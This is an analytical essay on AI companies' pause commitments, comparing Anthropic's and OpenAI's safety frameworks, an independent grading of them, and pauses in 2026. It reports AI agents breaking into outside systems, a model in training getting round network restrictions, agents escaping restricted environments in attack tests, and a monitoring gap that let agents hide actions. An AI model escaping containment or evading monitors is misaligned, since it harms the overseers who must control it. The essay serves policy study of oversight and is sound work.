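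On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic first had to meet the standard later that month, when it activated ASL-3, so it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

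Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when its models outgrew its safeguards, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) explained the decision more fully when it released the new version. It said that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

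These problems are good reasons to improve the tests and seek help from governments, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the pledge. A pause rule is meant to stop developers that cannot build adequate safeguards. The case for dropping the pledge depends on Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

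Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

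The change looks like a failure of time consistency, because Anthropic abandoned its plan as the time to carry it out approached. Anthropic could reply that it had learned something new about governments and its tests. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the original policy already relied on the hope that other companies and governments would join in by the time the hardest safeguards were needed.

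In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This permits a pause but does not require one, so whether Anthropic pauses depends on how cautious its management is.

### What the current rules require

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

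| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | A model with "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| What the halt covers | Development and deployment, as needed | Further development |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee |
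| What permits a restart | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, safeguards as good as rivals', or the loss of the lead, depending on the case | Safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| What rivals change | Whether Anthropic has to delay at all | The safeguards OpenAI requires, which it may adjust |

Anthropic calls its models "highly capable" only if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. For weaker models that could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain its safeguards but does not commit to a delay.

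Even for highly capable models, the policy commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" a pause in the hardest case, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that every close rival can contain the danger and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Strong evidence about every rival is harder to get when there are more of them. A developer that was 90 percent sure about each of five rivals would be only 59 percent sure about all five, if the five were independent.

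Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead if the argument for it relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. This makes it harder for managers to use competition as an excuse, though the founders' power over the Trust may weaken the check.

OpenAI's rule sets two levels of capability based on the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI will not release one without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model could open new routes. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development until it had. OpenAI sets that standard and judges whether it has met it.

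OpenAI may change its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Google DeepMind likewise said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If each company judges its safeguards against those of its rivals, all of them could become less careful without any one appearing to fall behind.

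### How an independent group graded the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scores each company on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports the scores with quotations and reasons.

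Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that followed the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting one another's practices.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
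| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues expect a company's framework to include a commitment to pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs, and to stay paused until it has adequate controls. They treat this commitment as part of risk analysis and evaluation, where even the combined best practices scored 39 percent. That score also covers other matters, such as how much risk a company will accept.

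Their main criticism of the pause rules is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. Outsiders therefore can't predict what would make such a company pause, or tell afterwards whether it broke its promise. Such wording also weakens California's power to fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, because a company can hardly violate a promise to consider something.

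The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they involve some judgement. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the highest grade went to a framework that still contained the pledge to pause.

### Must danger be shown, or ruled out?

A pause rule has to specify what a developer does when tests are inconclusive. It could require a pause only once the developer has shown that a model is dangerous, or it could require one unless the developer has ruled the danger out.

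In the running example, release is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 43 percent. A developer whose reasonable estimates range from 10 to 60 percent would release the model if its rule were to hold back only when danger has been shown, because some of those estimates are below 43 percent. It would withhold the model if its rule were to hold back unless danger has been ruled out, because some are above.

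A good test can make the choice between these rules unimportant. With the 80 percent test, both rules allow release after a clean result and forbid it after a flag.

AI developers have often been unable to establish whether a model's risk is high or low. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

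Anthropic and OpenAI have often applied stricter safeguards when they could not rule out the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). It said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

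Acting on unclear evidence is easiest to justify when the precaution only slightly reduces the value of release. Suppose extra safeguards would halve the risk from a dangerous model, from 20 to 10 percent, and subtract 5 from the value of release. To maximize expected value, the developer should release the model with the safeguards if the probability that it is dangerous is between about 5 and 85 percent, and without them only if the probability is lower.

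If the safeguards subtracted 50 instead, they would never be the best choice. The developer should release the model without them below 43 percent and abandon it above that.

This helps explain why Anthropic could act on unclear evidence in 2025 and still drop its pledge in 2026. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost but might not be able to do the same for the safeguards at higher levels. If it couldn't, an inconclusive test under the old pledge could have led to a long halt instead of a few more filters.

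In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, a much less disruptive precaution than a pause.

OpenAI also applies the stricter standard of proof to individual tasks during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models while they work and alerts staff if one seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing one activity by mistake wastes little time compared with mistakenly halting all training, which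 could waste months.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses at the two companies. The details come mostly from OpenAI's August posts, its *Path to Astra*, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its August pause in a post at the end of that month, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

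| When | What prompted it | What the company halted | Length | Basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by task | A separate check of each task |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Meeting the new controls |
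| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The break-in and the Astra results | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger defences and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The same two developments | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached outside systems during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | – |
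| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training got round network restrictions | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, attack tests, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | The public release planned for October | Shelved | – |
| Anthropic, November | Safety concerns | The next model's training run, and general release of new advanced models | Six weeks for the training run | A new start date in January |

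Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety during its August slowdown. This makes the slowdown more like Gan's pause with safety research than his pause in which all resources go to customers.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, using flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. It could have looked for them without halting training, but its strongest models would then have been training behind weak defences during the search.

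### Were the triggers written in advance?

The Astra case comes closest to a rule written in advance. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the Critical level. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that level, to allow time to work out further safeguards.

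In response, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it. It has since launched the model.

This may have complied with the rule, because the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But although OpenAI had written the trigger in advance, it had not written the full conditions for ending the halt. It settled many of the new security requirements after the model had approached the threshold, when it already had a valuable product waiting.

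Most of the other pauses from July to September followed incidents or test results that the framework's halt rule did not cover. In 2025, OpenAI listed a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards among the subjects it was still researching. If OpenAI found this tendency in a model with High or Critical capability, the framework called for stronger evidence that the safeguards would hold, rather than a halt.

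OpenAI had some warning that this might matter. In July 2026, it reported that its earlier models stopped at the limits of their restricted environment, but that a new model often looked for ways around them.

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own account, the company says it paused some uses of its models immediately after the break-in and gives the incident as one of two reasons for the wider slowdown. OpenAI may have already planned some of the measures, but the incident clearly affected when it paused.

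OpenAI has since written more specific triggers. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically halts training if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once staff order a halt, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

These triggers leave little room for argument, because whether a model has reached the internet is a matter of fact. They work well for containing an existing model, but they do not determine whether OpenAI should train a stronger one. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company introduced "safety cases" for that decision, which require evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Someone still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

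Anthropic's November delay also seems to have been a matter of judgement. Version 3.4 of its policy does not call for a six-week delay, though the company had kept its freedom to pause.

### Which decision rules do these pauses resemble?

Neither company published the probabilities behind its decisions, so outsiders can only compare what it did with what each rule would recommend.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were closer to minimax regret than to maxmin, a form of worst-case planning. Minimax regret tends to favour a limited precaution when both a full halt and carrying on could be serious mistakes. The restrictions also resemble worst-case planning, because OpenAI acted on a capability it had not confirmed, but a developer using maxmin with a very wide range of priors would probably have stopped all work on the model.

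OpenAI trained smaller models before its largest run. This fits value-of-information reasoning, because the smaller runs could test the safeguards at less risk. The approach helps only if small runs reveal the problems that a large run would have.

OpenAI's September restart looks like robust satisficing. The company resumed when it judged its defences good enough, so the length of the pause depended on how quickly it could repair them. Anthropic's training delay had a fixed end date.

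Anthropic's written policy is harder to match with a single rule. Under it, Anthropic would accept a delay if it had a clear lead, but not necessarily if a careless rival were close behind, even if its own model were equally dangerous in both cases. This makes sense if the company is comparing the expected results of pausing and continuing, given what rivals would do, but it does not fit a fixed ceiling on the risk from Anthropic's own models, like the one in the 2023 pledge.

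### What company accounts cannot show

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. Outsiders who relied on its announcements therefore could not question the restart beforehand.

They have also had little opportunity to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified this.

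OpenAI said that in its attack tests it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, and a capable agent might find it.

It is also unclear how much the companies gave up. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. But it did not say how much revenue or how much of its lead it lost. The longest pause in the table with a stated length is six weeks, so these cases are weak evidence about whether either company would accept a year-long pause.

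Even basic facts about who oversees the rules can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the break-in. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Public accounts are also much more likely to include cases where a company paused than cases where it considered pausing and went ahead. A company with eight recorded pauses might stop nearly every time it sees a warning, or it might usually carry on. To tell which, an outside reviewer would need to see every warning that reached the people in charge, including the ones they dismissed.
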